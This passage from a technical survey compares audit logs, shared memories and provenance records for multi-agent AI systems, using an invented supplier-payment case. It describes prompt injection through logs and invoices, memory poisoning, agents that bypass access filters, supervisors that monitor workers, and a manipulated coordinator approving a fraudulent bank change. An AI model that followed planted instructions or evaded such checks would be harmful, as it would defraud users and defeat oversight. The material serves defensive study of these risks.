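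The order in which software processes events can also change the result. In one of Nakajima's counterexamples, two behaviours react to the same event by writing different values to the same field, and the later value replaces the earlier one. Giving every behaviour its own field doesn't fully solve this, because one behaviour may read the state before or after another changes it. ActiveGraph always uses the same order, so ordinary tests pass and the dependence on order stays hidden until a developer changes the queue or runs behaviours in parallel.

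Nakajima then checked all 317,296 possible branching points in 5,540 logs from an archived experiment. He could rebuild the state at each point, but this did not show that the run could continue from there.

| Position of the branching point | Number | Can the branch continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run's first model call | 160,076 | Yes |
| After a completed model call | 120,969 | Only if it reuses the stored responses |
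| Between a request to a model and its response | 36,251 | No |

These verdicts assume that the branch starts in an environment that matches the copied part of the log. That is a large assumption when agents act on the real world, because a branch cannot undo actions recorded in the part of the log it discards. If the auditor branches the payment case after event 2, the new log contains no transfer, but the supplier still has the money. The 121 branches that people had made in the archive all copied their histories without a mismatch, but none started after a model call.

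### LogAct

ActiveGraph records what agents have done, whereas LogAct uses the log to decide what they may do. In *LogAct* (April 2026), Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues at Meta divide each agent into components that communicate through the agent's log. In the payment case, these components would work as follows.

1. The driver calls the model and logs its output, along with an intention to transfer 18,400 euros.
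2. One or more voters read the intention and log their votes. A voter can be a fixed set of rules or another language model.
3. The decider reads the votes and logs a commit or an abort.
4. If there is a commit, the executor makes the transfer and logs the result.

The log therefore contains the intention before any money moves. If the executor crashed during the transfer, its replacement would know what the executor had been trying to do, but would have to check with the bank whether the payment had gone through.

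Every agent has its own log, and each component may add and read only certain types of entry.

| Entry type | Who adds it | Who reads it | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Users and other agents | Driver | The user's instruction |
| Inference output | Driver | Driver, some voters | The model's reply |
| Intention | Driver | Voters | The proposed transfer |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, some voters | "Allow" or "block" |
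| Commit | Decider | Executor | Permission to pay |
| Abort | Decider | Driver | Refusal to pay |
| Result | Executor | Driver | The invoice text, the bank's confirmation |
| Policy | Administrators | All components | The rules for voting |

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a job that calculated checksums for about 2,000 folders. They stopped a slow agent after 1,184 folders and gave its logged intentions to a new agent. The new agent investigated for about half a minute, found and replaced the inefficient code, and finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The example is favourable because it was the eighth run of the task and the researchers chose it for being unusually slow.

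### Supervisors that read the logs

LogAct also lets agents inspect one another's logs. To test whether this helps, Balakrishnan and colleagues had a coordinator and six worker agents add type annotations to a large Python codebase. These annotations state what kind of data each part of a program handles. In the basic version, agents sent each other mail, for example to claim files. The second version added a supervisor that periodically read the agents' logs and mailed them useful information.

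With the supervisor, the team completed 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, or about half as many tokens per file. Early in the run, the workers struggled with basic problems, such as how to build the code, and the supervisor passed one worker's fix on to the others. Later it helped them avoid working on the same files.

The six workers did not read each other's logs in this experiment. Balakrishnan and colleagues also tried asking agents to share news with each other, but the agents tended to forget as task information filled their contexts, and a single dedicated reader worked better.

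The result is promising, but Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each version, so the difference could partly reflect chance. The second team also had both an extra agent and access to the logs, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A fairer control would be a supervisor that received only the workers' messages.

*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on CooperBench, the test of paired programming agents. A supervisor that watched both agents' traces and stepped in before they conflicted raised the success rate from 28.8% to 54.7%. Shepherd's append-only trace records an action's intention and outcome as separate events, so the supervisor can intervene between the two. The supervisor can also branch an agent's work and discard the branch, so the gain comes from both reading the traces and controlling the agents.

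Access to failed attempts may also be useful. For a card-game competition, Nakajima had AI tools propose about 80 changes to a game-playing program, and he accepted an estimated 20 to 30 of them. The log kept the rejected changes, so the tools could look up what had already failed. *Regimes* (2026) applies the same idea to a loop for improving agents, recording every decision to keep or discard a change as an event. Neither source tests whether access to past failures improved results.

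### What remains of write and read isolation

A shared log can preserve write isolation because agents need to add entries but never to change old ones. *L3M* (2026) is stricter than LogAct and lets only one process, the sequencer, write to an agent's log. Models, tools and users send signals to the sequencer, which records those consistent with the existing log. A single writer also settles the order of events, which ActiveGraph leaves unresolved when several writers share a log. *ESAA* (2026) reports that four different agents worked concurrently with a shared event log and that its state could be rebuilt and verified, but the project had only 86 events.

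However, write isolation protects only the history. If an agent wrongly adds "the supplier is approved", every earlier event stays intact, but the computed notes now contain a false approval that other agents will read. The auditor can later find out who added it. In LogAct, the executor could also report a transfer that never happened, making the log inaccurate. Protecting any of these logs from the operator requires a hash chain and an outside witness, as with AISAC's trace.

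Using one log as both record and shared state mostly removes read isolation. In ActiveGraph, behaviours read a graph computed from the log. In LogAct, the driver reads mail, model outputs, aborts and results, but not votes. Hiding the votes is useful because an agent that could read a voter's reasons might learn to phrase its requests so that they pass. Anthropic accepts the loss of read isolation in its hosted service because nobody can reliably predict which parts of a history an agent will need later.

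Agents that read the log may encounter instructions planted in it. LogAct's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, suggest that a model with very limited powers can handle them. Without voters, 48.2% of attacks on an older model succeeded. A voter with fixed rules reduced this to 1.4%, but it also blocked legitimate actions, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 49.5%. Adding a second voter, a language model that read the relevant log entries and could overrule the first, raised completion to 78.4% without letting more attacks through.

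That second voter could only vote, whereas a worker that reads the same text can act on it, subject to the vote. The test probably also overstates how well the rules work, because a model wrote them after studying the older model's runs on the benchmark. A supervisor also adds risk because it reads many logs and sends mail to every worker. If it accepted a planted instruction as genuine, that instruction could reach the whole team.

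A shared log exposes one user's details to every agent that can read it, and deleting those details later means removing them from the log, its snapshots and everything computed from it. Some parties must not share a log at all. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes an airline whose agent negotiates with several hotels for rooms for stranded passengers. The hotels' agents may each need a record of their own agreement with the airline, but they must not see each other's offers.

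A shared log takes little storage, but it can quickly become long for a model to read. A simple 30-second task in LogAct produced about 80 kilobytes, of which 70 were the agent's opening instructions. If an agent kept adding the other 10 kilobytes every 30 seconds, the log would grow by about 1.2 megabytes an hour, or roughly 300,000 tokens at four characters each. A supervisor of six agents would have to read six times as much.

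Rebuilding the state also takes longer as the log grows. ActiveGraph replays the log from the beginning, even when it holds a million events. Fowler suggests saving a snapshot of the state and applying only later events, which works as long as nobody deletes the earlier events that an auditor might need. Readers can use a search index instead of the full text. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a shared log for hand-offs between different coding agents, treats such indexes as disposable copies, so an error in one doesn't damage the record.

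### Permissions by entry type

Permissions by entry type could restore some read isolation without hiding the whole log. These are fairly easy to build because the software already labels each entry. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a toolkit for programming agents, hides some types of event from the model, including requests to compress the history and records of what the compression left out. An auditor can therefore see what a summary removed even though the agent cannot.

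In the invented payment example, LogAct would record the user's instruction as mail and the invoice as the result of a tool call. A payment agent that could read the team's mail but not its results would find "approved suppliers only" without seeing anything an attacker had written in the invoice. The recovery experiment also suggests that one type of entry can be enough, since the new agent received only the old agent's intentions. But someone chose to send it those entries, so the experiment did not test an enforced permission.

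LogAct's types describe an entry's function in the loop but indicate little about where its content came from or who may see it, so they are too coarse to rely on alone. Mail can come from the user, another agent or an outsider, and these senders should not have the same authority. An intention is the model's own text, but it may repeat a planted instruction that the model has just read. A tool result may contain a harmless error message or a customer's medical history.

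Finer types would help with mail. A designer could give the user's instructions a separate type that only the user's interface can add and every agent on the team can read. This would be a workable compromise for many teams because it gives agents the original conditions and keeps most untrusted text out of their contexts.

The airline's negotiating agent could hide every entry about one hotel's offer from the other hotels and still reveal something about that offer through its next bid, because a sensible counter-offer depends on the other offers. *From Conversations to Commitments* therefore applies its automatic release rule only to fixed values, not to adaptive negotiation.

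## Shared memory that carries provenance and access rules

In a fourth design, every entry in the shared memory includes its writer, its sources, the time it was written and a list of who may see it. The memory service checks these fields at each read. An agent can then learn where an entry came from without access to the whole audit trail.

### The entry and the scope rule

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (June 2026) defines a write to the memory as

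$$w_i = (a_i, c_i, s_i, t_i, p_i).$$

Agent $a_i$ writes content $c_i$ at time $t_i$. The scope $s_i$ restricts read access to a single agent, a team, the whole organisation, or a group defined by a policy. The provenance $p_i$ lists the entry's source and any earlier entries it derives from. In the invented payment case, the research agent's note would have the payments team as its scope and the invoice as its source.

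Let $r_j$ be the entries that agent $a_j$ receives from a search, and $G$ the organisation's policies. The scope rule is

$$w_i \in r_j \implies \mathrm{auth}(a_j, s_i, G),$$

which means that an agent receives an entry only if the policies entitle it to see entries with that scope. A search has five steps:

1. Find entries whose meaning resembles the query.
2. Remove entries that the agent may not see.
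3. Resolve conflicts between older and newer entries.
4. Attach each entry's provenance.
5. Rank the remaining entries and deliver them.

When a newer entry replaces an older one, the service marks the older one as outdated but keeps it. An auditor could therefore see that a supplier was not on the approved list on the day it was paid, even if someone added it the next day.

### Tests of a live service

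MemClaw is a working memory service built on this design. Its makers co-wrote the paper and also wrote the test program. They tested the live service on 30 May 2026 and acknowledge that an independent test would carry more weight.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild chains of four entries from their source links | 50 of 50 rebuilt, all with the right writers |
| Find a fact that a member of the same team has shared | 117 of 120 searches succeeded |
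| Find another team's fact in the same propagation test | 0 of 80 searches succeeded |
| Find a secret outside the searcher's scope | 72 of 164 searches succeeded |
| Replace an old entry when a contradictory one enters the memory | 90 of 90 replaced |

The two tests of searches across scopes gave conflicting results, and the paper does not explain why. In the test with secrets, the searches used an organisation-wide key and specified the searcher's team as a filter. The 72 leaks therefore show that the filter was unreliable, but not that an agent got past the limits on its own key.

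A separate test of direct lookup found that an agent with no right to read other teams' entries could fetch one if it knew the entry's identifier. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same organisation. After a repair the next day, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests in a new test and allowed all 48 legitimate ones. The paper reports no such retest for search.

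Another fault came from the order of two checks. MemClaw first rejects any new entry whose text is nearly the same as an existing one. A second program then looks for contradictions, such as two entries that give different locations for one server. But contradictory statements often have almost the same wording, so the duplicate filter can reject the newer one before the contradiction detector checks it. The filter rejected 206 of 400 test writes, and MemClaw stored both entries for only 90 of 200 contradictory pairs. Some of these rejections happened because the test sentences were repetitive, and the paper could not separate this effect from the similarity of contradictory statements in general.

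If the memory contained "The supplier is approved" and an agent tried to add "The supplier is not approved", the filter might discard the correction and leave the old claim in place, which could affect the payment. The paper suggests running the contradiction detector first whenever an entry has a structured subject, property and value.

### Declared and observed links

MemClaw's perfect provenance score shows that it preserves the links it receives, but not that those links are true or complete. Each test chain consisted of an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check. The test program wrote all four entries, declared the previous entry as each one's parent, and then followed these links back to the start. If an agent used a web page and three notes but declared only one note, MemClaw would still rebuild the declared chain perfectly, without the web page or the other two notes.

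Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish between provenance links that software records as it runs, those that a person or model infers afterwards, and those that the agent declares itself, which they consider the weakest. Even a correct link shows only where the content came from, not that the source supports it. The writer's identity is easier to establish, because MemClaw can take it from the agent's key and ignore any name the agent supplies.

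When an agent retrieves entries from shared memory and then writes a new one, MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records the retrieved entries as the new entry's parents, whether or not the agent mentions them. It also signs each entry and stores each entry's fingerprint in a Merkle tree. Deleting an entry adds a record of the deletion and leaves the original fingerprint in place, so the shared memory can provide some of the evidence that an audit trail would.

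Automatic links avoid many omissions but include entries that the agent retrieved and ignored. MemLineage can therefore use a second model to score each parent's influence from 0 to 1, and disregard parents that score below a threshold. In a scripted test, the score started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each retelling. By the fifth step it was about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would have disconnected the last entry from its untrusted source. By default, MemLineage treats an entry with no parent above the threshold as trusted, which helps an attacker who can lower the scores. Ouyang and Hou note that an operator can reverse this default, but that doing so causes more false alarms.

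### How MAP-Graph uses an entry's ancestry

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) uses the recorded links to decide which entries an agent may read and what it may do with them. Each entry records its identifier, content, owner, visibility, sources and parent entries, an optional trust label, and other metadata. The software fills in the parent entries based on what the agent retrieved and which sources it could see.

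A new entry inherits the access restrictions of its parents. If the finance and legal teams can read one parent but only finance can read the other, only finance can read the new entry. If no agent can read both parents, only the agent that wrote the new entry can read it.

MAP-Graph also calculates how far an agent $a$ should trust an entry $m$:

$$\rho(m,a) = S \cdot I \cdot F \cdot P \cdot V \cdot A,$$

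with the result limited to between 0 and 1.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Lowest trust among the original sources | 0.80 if no source is recorded |
| $I$ | Penalty for problems in the ancestry | 0.25 for untrusted, 0.45 for private, 0.15 for revoked, multiplied together |
| $F$ | Loss from summaries and retellings | Never below 0.35 |
| $P$ | Whether the agent may read the entry | 0 or 1 |
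| $V$ | Bonus for highly trusted ancestors | At most 1.20 |
| $A$ | Reliability of the writer | 0.95 by default |

Suppose an agent summarises a note about an untrusted invoice whose source trust is 0.6. With no bonus and the default reliability, the summary's trust is

$$0.6 \times 0.25 \times 0.87 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.12.$$

Search multiplies this value by the entry's similarity to the query and returns the five best results. Before any action, a gate checks the supporting entries again. At least one must have a trust value of 0.30 or more for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The gate also blocks a high-risk action if any supporting entry has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

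If someone revokes a source, MAP-Graph stops agents from reading it and applies a trust penalty to the entries that cite it directly. Entries that depend on it indirectly receive the penalty the next time the software calculates their trust. MAP-Graph keeps all these entries, so an auditor can still see which ones depended on the source.

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 artificial tasks from office work, programming and research. In each task, the system had to allow a proposed action, block it, remove sensitive content or ask for another check. They compared it with seven other systems, including simplified versions of MemLineage, G-Memory (which organises past interactions as a graph) and Collaborative Memory (which divides entries into private and shared tiers). Another had the same labels on each entry as MAP-Graph but did not trace the entry's ancestors.

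| System | Success | Exactly right decision | Unsafe actions | Unauthorised reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.5% | 40.4% | 28.8% | No attempts |
| One shared memory, similarity search only | 67.3% | 40.9% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Separate memory for each agent | 69.2% | 41.6% | 25.6% | No attempts |
| G-Memory, adapted | 66.0% | 37.6% | 29.2% | 100% |
| Collaborative Memory, adapted | 69.1% | 41.9% | 26.6% | 43.1% |
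| MemLineage, adapted | 74.4% | 51.1% | 21.2% | 100% |
| Same labels, no ancestry | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% | 43.1% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |

The success rate is generous because any intervention counts as a success when the system should not have allowed the action. MAP-Graph made 737 wrong decisions. In 601 of them, it was right to intervene but chose the wrong kind of intervention. It intervened needlessly in 95 and allowed an unsafe action in the other 41.

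The system with the same labels but no ancestry performed far worse than MAP-Graph, which suggests that tracing ancestors is worthwhile. But it also lacked MAP-Graph's trust calculation, so ancestry may not explain the whole gap.

Removing MAP-Graph's permission filter raised the share of exactly right decisions to 78.6%, because agents had more information, but it also let every attempted unauthorised read succeed. The gate still stopped nearly all unsafe actions, although the agents had already seen the restricted entries. Measuring only the final decisions would have made removing the filter look like an improvement.

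The tasks came from templates, each system was run only once, and the main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With another small model, GLM-4-9B, the system without ancestry had a higher success rate than MAP-Graph (88.9% versus 86.3%), though it still allowed more unsafe actions. The tasks also supplied correct labels for trust, privacy and revocation. A real system would have to assign these labels itself, and a wrong label on a source would affect everything derived from it.

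### Why trust labels spread

Many systems give a new entry the lowest trust level among its inputs. *ClawMMU* (2026) traces this rule to a security policy that Biba described in 1977. The rule prevents authority collapse, in which an outsider's claim gains the user's authority in memory. But without an exception, labels accumulate and are never removed. If an agent summarizes the user's instruction together with an invoice, the summary becomes untrusted because of the invoice, and so does anything another agent writes after reading it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

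Secrecy labels spread in the same way. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents that kept every label they received. Labels spread further when information had to pass through intermediaries. With five agents and four sensitive calls among 20, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it.

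Broad labels can also raise false alarms and miss real influences. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES, a system that passes labels along with data, with its own method of tracking influence. In 140 control cases where a source had no influence on the later action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and the new method raised one. Across the whole test, FIDES missed 92 of 200 real influences, and the new method missed 13.

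An entry labeled untrusted may still be true, because the label describes how the entry arrived. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested ranking untrusted entries lower in search results. False statements making up 1.2% of a memory cut an agent's accuracy from 85% to 30%, and a filter that scanned new entries for attacks caught none of them. The system's normal penalty for untrusted entries made no detectable difference. A larger penalty worked well when the answers came from trusted channels, and raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a memory whose untrusted entries were mostly harmless. But when the answers came from untrusted channels, the search found no relevant evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

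Karunanidhi found no penalty that resisted the attack without also shutting out useful untrusted entries. The proposed alternative, which nobody has yet built, would control how many of the search results can come from each kind of entry.

### Removing labels and restoring trust

One remedy is to label individual memory items, as *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes, so that one bad item need not affect everything else in the store. Labels can still spread when a model reads several items together, because a cautious system assumes the output used all of them.

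*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify which inputs affected a model's output. It examines the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another. A classifier trained on labelled examples then decides which inputs affected the output, and the system drops the labels of the rest. In tests on AgentDojo, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and wrongly removed 3.9% of the necessary ones. None of the 34 attacks got through a policy that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels. If the original model's attention is not available, another model can read the recorded text instead.

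Sightline would help little with the summary in the payment case, because the invoice did influence it. Someone with the right authority has to restore trust in such entries. *PerMIT* (2026) shows the untrusted entry to the user and, if the user confirms it, stores a trusted copy. The original stays in place with its old label, so an auditor can see where the content came from and that the user accepted it.

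Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, ties approval to a specific action instead. A monitor records each memory entry's origin based on the channel it arrived on, and any text derived from the entry keeps that origin even if an agent rewords it. An untrusted entry can influence a payment only if two independent trusted parties confirm the payee, or if the user approves the exact payee and amount. The user's approval works once, and changing either detail cancels it. In Louck's tests with eight models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against earlier defences and never against this one. The protection depends on the monitor identifying channels correctly.

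### The payment under these rules

MAP-Graph would block the invented payment if its designer had classified payments as high-risk and invoices as untrusted. But it would also block payments to approved suppliers, because their invoices come from outside too.

MemLineage's more practical option is a separate rule for each argument of a tool call. The designer could let the invoice supply the amount but require the approved list to confirm the payee. As with Agentic Redux, the payment would then fail despite the faulty summary, but only if the designer knew about the condition in advance.

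Without such a rule, the summary could have correct provenance, including its writer, scope, time and parents, and still omit the condition. As in the contract-centred runtime, the payment agent could follow a link to the user's original instruction if the scope allowed it, but it might not do so.

Louck's design would ask the user to approve 18,400 euros for a named supplier even if the agent had not looked into the payment. The user might notice that the supplier was not on the list. But a user who receives such a request for every invoice may soon approve them without reading the name.

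## How records are joined across hand-offs and organisations

Provenance fields and access rules work only inside the memory service that enforces them. Many tasks pass through systems that don't share memory, such as a supplier's booking agent or a bank. Each system keeps its own log, so an auditor has to join the logs.

### Why accurate logs can miss a joint cause

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket and no right to cancel. Even if all three companies logged their own steps accurately, the user may not know which one to ask for a refund. To find where the request changed, somebody has to compare what each agent sent with what the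 next one received. Separate logs may contain nothing to show that a sent entry and a received entry record the same message.

Three kinds of link solve most of this problem.

- A **trace identifier** is the same on every record of one task, so an auditor can collect those records from different logs.
- A **parent identifier** points to the record of the step that led to this one. It gives the order of events more reliably than clock times, which may differ between companies.
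- A **content fingerprint** shows that the text one party received is exactly the text another party sent.

Records can be linked without any agent reading them. The harness can send the identifiers in a web request header, which ordinary software handles, and keep them out of the model's context. Only the auditor opens the logs, so the links are compatible with read isolation.

Fingerprints match only when the copies are exact. A summary has a different fingerprint from the notes it replaces, so the harness has to put both in one record. The invented payment might produce the following records, all with the same trace identifier.

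| Record | Step | Parent | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness copies the user's instruction into the notes | None | f201 (instruction) | 8ad3 (notes) |
| 2 | The research agent adds the invoice details | 1 | 8ad3, 60b7 (invoice) | e94c (longer notes) |
| 3 | The harness has the notes summarised | 2 | e94c | 17d2 (summary) |
| 4 | The payment agent requests the transfer | 3 | 17d2 | 5b3e (request) |
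| 5 | The bank makes the transfer | 4 | 5b3e | c6a0 (confirmation) |

The auditor starts at the bank and works backwards. The request's fingerprint, 5b3e, leads to record 4, and the payment agent's input, 17d2, leads to record 3. The auditor opens the saved texts behind e94c and 17d2 and finds the three words in only one of them. If record 3 were missing, 17d2 would match no earlier output, so the auditor would know that a step was missing but not what had happened in it.

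The table tracks content, but an auditor also needs to know who had the authority to order the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from. In the payment case, authority passes from the user to the payment agent, while the supplier's name and the amount come from the invoice. An auditor who confused the two graphs might treat the invoice as a source of permission.

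### Looking for the responsible step in ordinary traces

When the links between records weren't logged, an investigator has to infer them. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests how well software can do this. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labelled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. In an early result on this benchmark, software found the right step 14.2% of the time.

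Later results are better but still poor. *When Only the Final Text Survives* reports that a small model found the step in up to 25.5% of cases and the agent in up to 54.3%. Those tests mainly used the 126 runs from automatically generated teams, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 14.2%. DeFA, a method from October 2026, works out which events depended on which and traces the failure back through those dependencies. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it identified both agents and steps more accurately than the other methods its developers compared on Who&When.

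DeFA still has to infer the dependencies from the trace. Shah and Kathrotia argue that the harness should record them as they arise. They also cite research on software repairs that passed their tests but left the program vulnerable. In those repairs, the error rarely began at the edit itself, and judges agreed least about its origin when the trace contained only the final file.

### Recording every transfer of state

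Shah and Kathrotia identify eight kinds of transfer in which the harness moves information between stores or agents, and propose a record for each.

| Transfer | Main contents of the record | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, trust and secrecy labels, fingerprint | The invoice, labelled untrusted |
| Context assembly | Fingerprints of the rules, tool descriptions and memories loaded | The payment agent's instructions |
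| Compaction | Conditions and identifiers kept or dropped, link to the full text | The loss of "approved suppliers only" |
| Memory write | Writer, sources, authority of the new entry | The research agent's note, if saved for later tasks |
| Consolidation | Entries merged, replaced or revoked | None |
| Action | Tool, arguments, approval, number of times used | The transfer |
| Rollback | Versions of the files, transcript, memory and server cache | None |
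| Delegation | Task, inputs and permissions passed on, result returned | The hand-off to the payment agent |

All eight records share one format with six groups of fields:

1. the type of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the previous record's fingerprint;
2. the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the approval in force;
3. the identifiers, fingerprints and labels of the inputs;
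4. the same details for the outputs;
5. the checks that the harness ran, their results, and any conditions that still apply;
6. for actions and rollbacks, the matching versions of the environment, transcript, memory and server cache.

The delegation record covers both directions of a hand-off. When one agent passes a task to another, the harness records what the second agent was given and which permissions came with it. The harness can check, without using a model, that these permissions don't exceed the sender's. When the result comes back, the harness adds the result's fingerprint and labels to the record, so text from an untrusted web page keeps its label after the second agent has worked on it.

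Compaction is harder to check. Comparing the text before and after a summary will reveal a missing invoice number, but it can't reliably show whether a condition has been lost, because a model may have rephrased the condition without changing its meaning. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness extract the user's conditions before any untrusted text enters the context. After each summary, a model checks whether every condition is still there, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. In the payment case, this check could have prevented the payment as well as explained it.

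The links also depend on the saved text. If a memory came from an old conversation, Shah and Kathrotia want the operator to keep the relevant part of that conversation for as long as the memory exists.

### The 240-run test

Shah and Kathrotia compared their records with two ordinary kinds of log, one containing only tool calls and one following OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for tracing software. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, a trace identifier and its parent span's identifier. Its conventions for generative AI add details such as a component's role and a tool call's identifier.

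OpenTelemetry therefore already provides two of the three links. According to Shah and Kathrotia, its AI spans lack trust and secrecy labels, a comparison of the text before and after compaction, and a count of how often an agent has used an approval. An organisation could add these without replacing its tracing software, because the harness can send the new records as spans.

The test had 120 normal runs and 120 with a planted fault. There were six families of fault, with 20 runs each:

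- hidden instructions with a forged source;
- conditions lost in compaction;
- memories that gained false authority;
- old approvals reused after a rollback;
- leftover server caches;
- subagents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled labels.

| Type of record | Faults detected | False alarms in normal runs | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
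| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records without model checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The false alarms with OpenTelemetry arose because its spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked like violations. Without model checks, the transfer records missed only conditions lost through paraphrasing in a summary. The words "approved suppliers only" contain no number or name to search for, so a simple comparison might also have missed their loss.

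Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields to see which ones mattered. Without the fingerprints and labels of inputs and outputs, the share of responsible steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the approvals and cache versions, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

The main weakness of this test is that Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults their records were designed to catch. The result confirms that the fields work as intended and that ordinary logs lack the necessary information, but it gives little idea of how the records would perform on unexpected faults or in production systems, where Shah and Kathrotia have not yet tested them. A more demanding test would use faults chosen by people who had never seen the record format.

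The overhead was small. Over 20,000 calls, seven of the eight types of transfer added a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each. Compaction added 81.6 microseconds because the harness had to compare the old and new text. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the storage of full texts and the model calls that check meaning. Agents that work from screenshots would need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

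### Agents that find each other through a protocol

Agents from different organisations need common rules for finding each other and exchanging messages. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested three such protocols: A2A, which Google introduced; ANP, which is decentralised; and BCS, in which a central service coordinates the agents.

The study uses 975 pairs of tasks in finance, healthcare, logistics, research and travel. The two versions in each pair have the same goal, agents and tools, but in the harmful version, one legitimate participant misuses something it normally controls, such as its public description.

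In one pair, a company checks a supplier's request to change its bank account. The official record shows that nobody has authorised the change, so the company should keep paying the old account. In the harmful version, a different service advertises itself as the source for such checks. The coordinator selects it, and the service replies that the change is authorised. The payment agent then applies the same rule as before and marks the new account as ready for use. Its log would show a valid reply and a correctly applied rule, because the mistake occurred earlier, when the coordinator chose the service.

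To test attribution, Liu and colleagues gave a model two versions of the evidence from each harmful run and asked it to name the responsible agents. One version contained the protocol's logs. The other also linked the choice of participant to the message that participant delivered, the agent that used the message and the final effect. The score, Audit-F1, combines the share of responsible agents found with the share of accusations that were correct.

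| Protocol | Protocol's own logs | With linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100% |
| ANP | 0% | 93.9% |
| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's logs recorded who had connected to whom and whether the call had worked, but not which agent had used the result. BCS did much better because its central service recorded each session's members and the routes of their messages. Even so, it scored only 11.1% when the wrong participant had taken on a role. Its logs recorded that the participant was in the session, but not how it had been selected or whether it was authorised for the role.

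The links can also show that more than one agent contributed to an outcome. In one A2A task, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. An advisory agent suggested a different address for the next step, and the coordinator treated the suggestion as an instruction. The agent at that address returned an assessment that changed the payment from "pending review" to "approved". A2A's own log contained the messages and the approval but did not connect the unauthorised address to the suggestion. With the links, an auditor could determine that the advisory agent proposed the address and the coordinator adopted it.

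An auditor also needs evidence that an agent acted on a message. With one model, false claims sent over ANP got through in 97.3% of cases but changed the outcome in only 7.1% of those, mostly because later agents checked or ignored them. An auditor who had only delivery records would often blame a message that had done no harm.

The rise to 95.5% probably overstates what companies could achieve. Liu and colleagues controlled every participant and could record the whole run, while real companies would have to agree to keep matching records and disclose them. Each harmful run also had only one manipulating participant, so the test did not cover agents that work together to hide their actions.

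### Recording whose authority an agent used

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a compact record of authority for every action. SARC is a framework for turning legal and business rules into checks that run while agents work. Each entry in its trace contains an attribution tuple:

$$\alpha = \langle \mathbf{P}, \text{planner}, \text{executor}, \text{tool}, \text{auth}, C_{\text{eval}} \rangle.$$

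| Part | Meaning | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{P}$ | The chain from the original requester through each agent | User, payment agent |
| Planner | The agent that chose the action | Payment agent |
| Executor | The agent that called the tool | Payment agent |
| Tool | The tool it called | Bank transfer |
| Auth | The authority common to everyone in the chain | Up to 20,000 euros, approved suppliers only |
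| $C_{\text{eval}}$ | The rules the software checked, with the results | Amount below the limit: passed |

The last two rows alone would reveal the problem, because the authority includes a condition on suppliers that is missing from the list of checks.

For a chain of participants $p_0$ to $p_k$, the authority is the intersection of what each of them may do:

$$\text{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \text{authority}(p_i).$$

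Authority can therefore shrink but never grow as a task moves along the chain. Even if the payment agent's bank login allowed transfers of 50,000 euros to anyone, the user's stricter limits would still apply. This works only if the software stores those limits as data, separately from notes that may be shortened when summarised.

SARC arranges the trace as a tree. When a lead agent delegates work, the software attaches the other agent's complete records below the delegation step. Besanson warns against replacing these records with a summary such as "the agent decided to pay", because the summary would not show who acted for whom and with what authority.

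Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. A checker found no structural errors in the traces, such as a missing attribution chain. The experiment mainly measured whether the system enforced its rules, so it does not show that the tuple helps an auditor find a cause spread across several agents.

### Drafts for a common format

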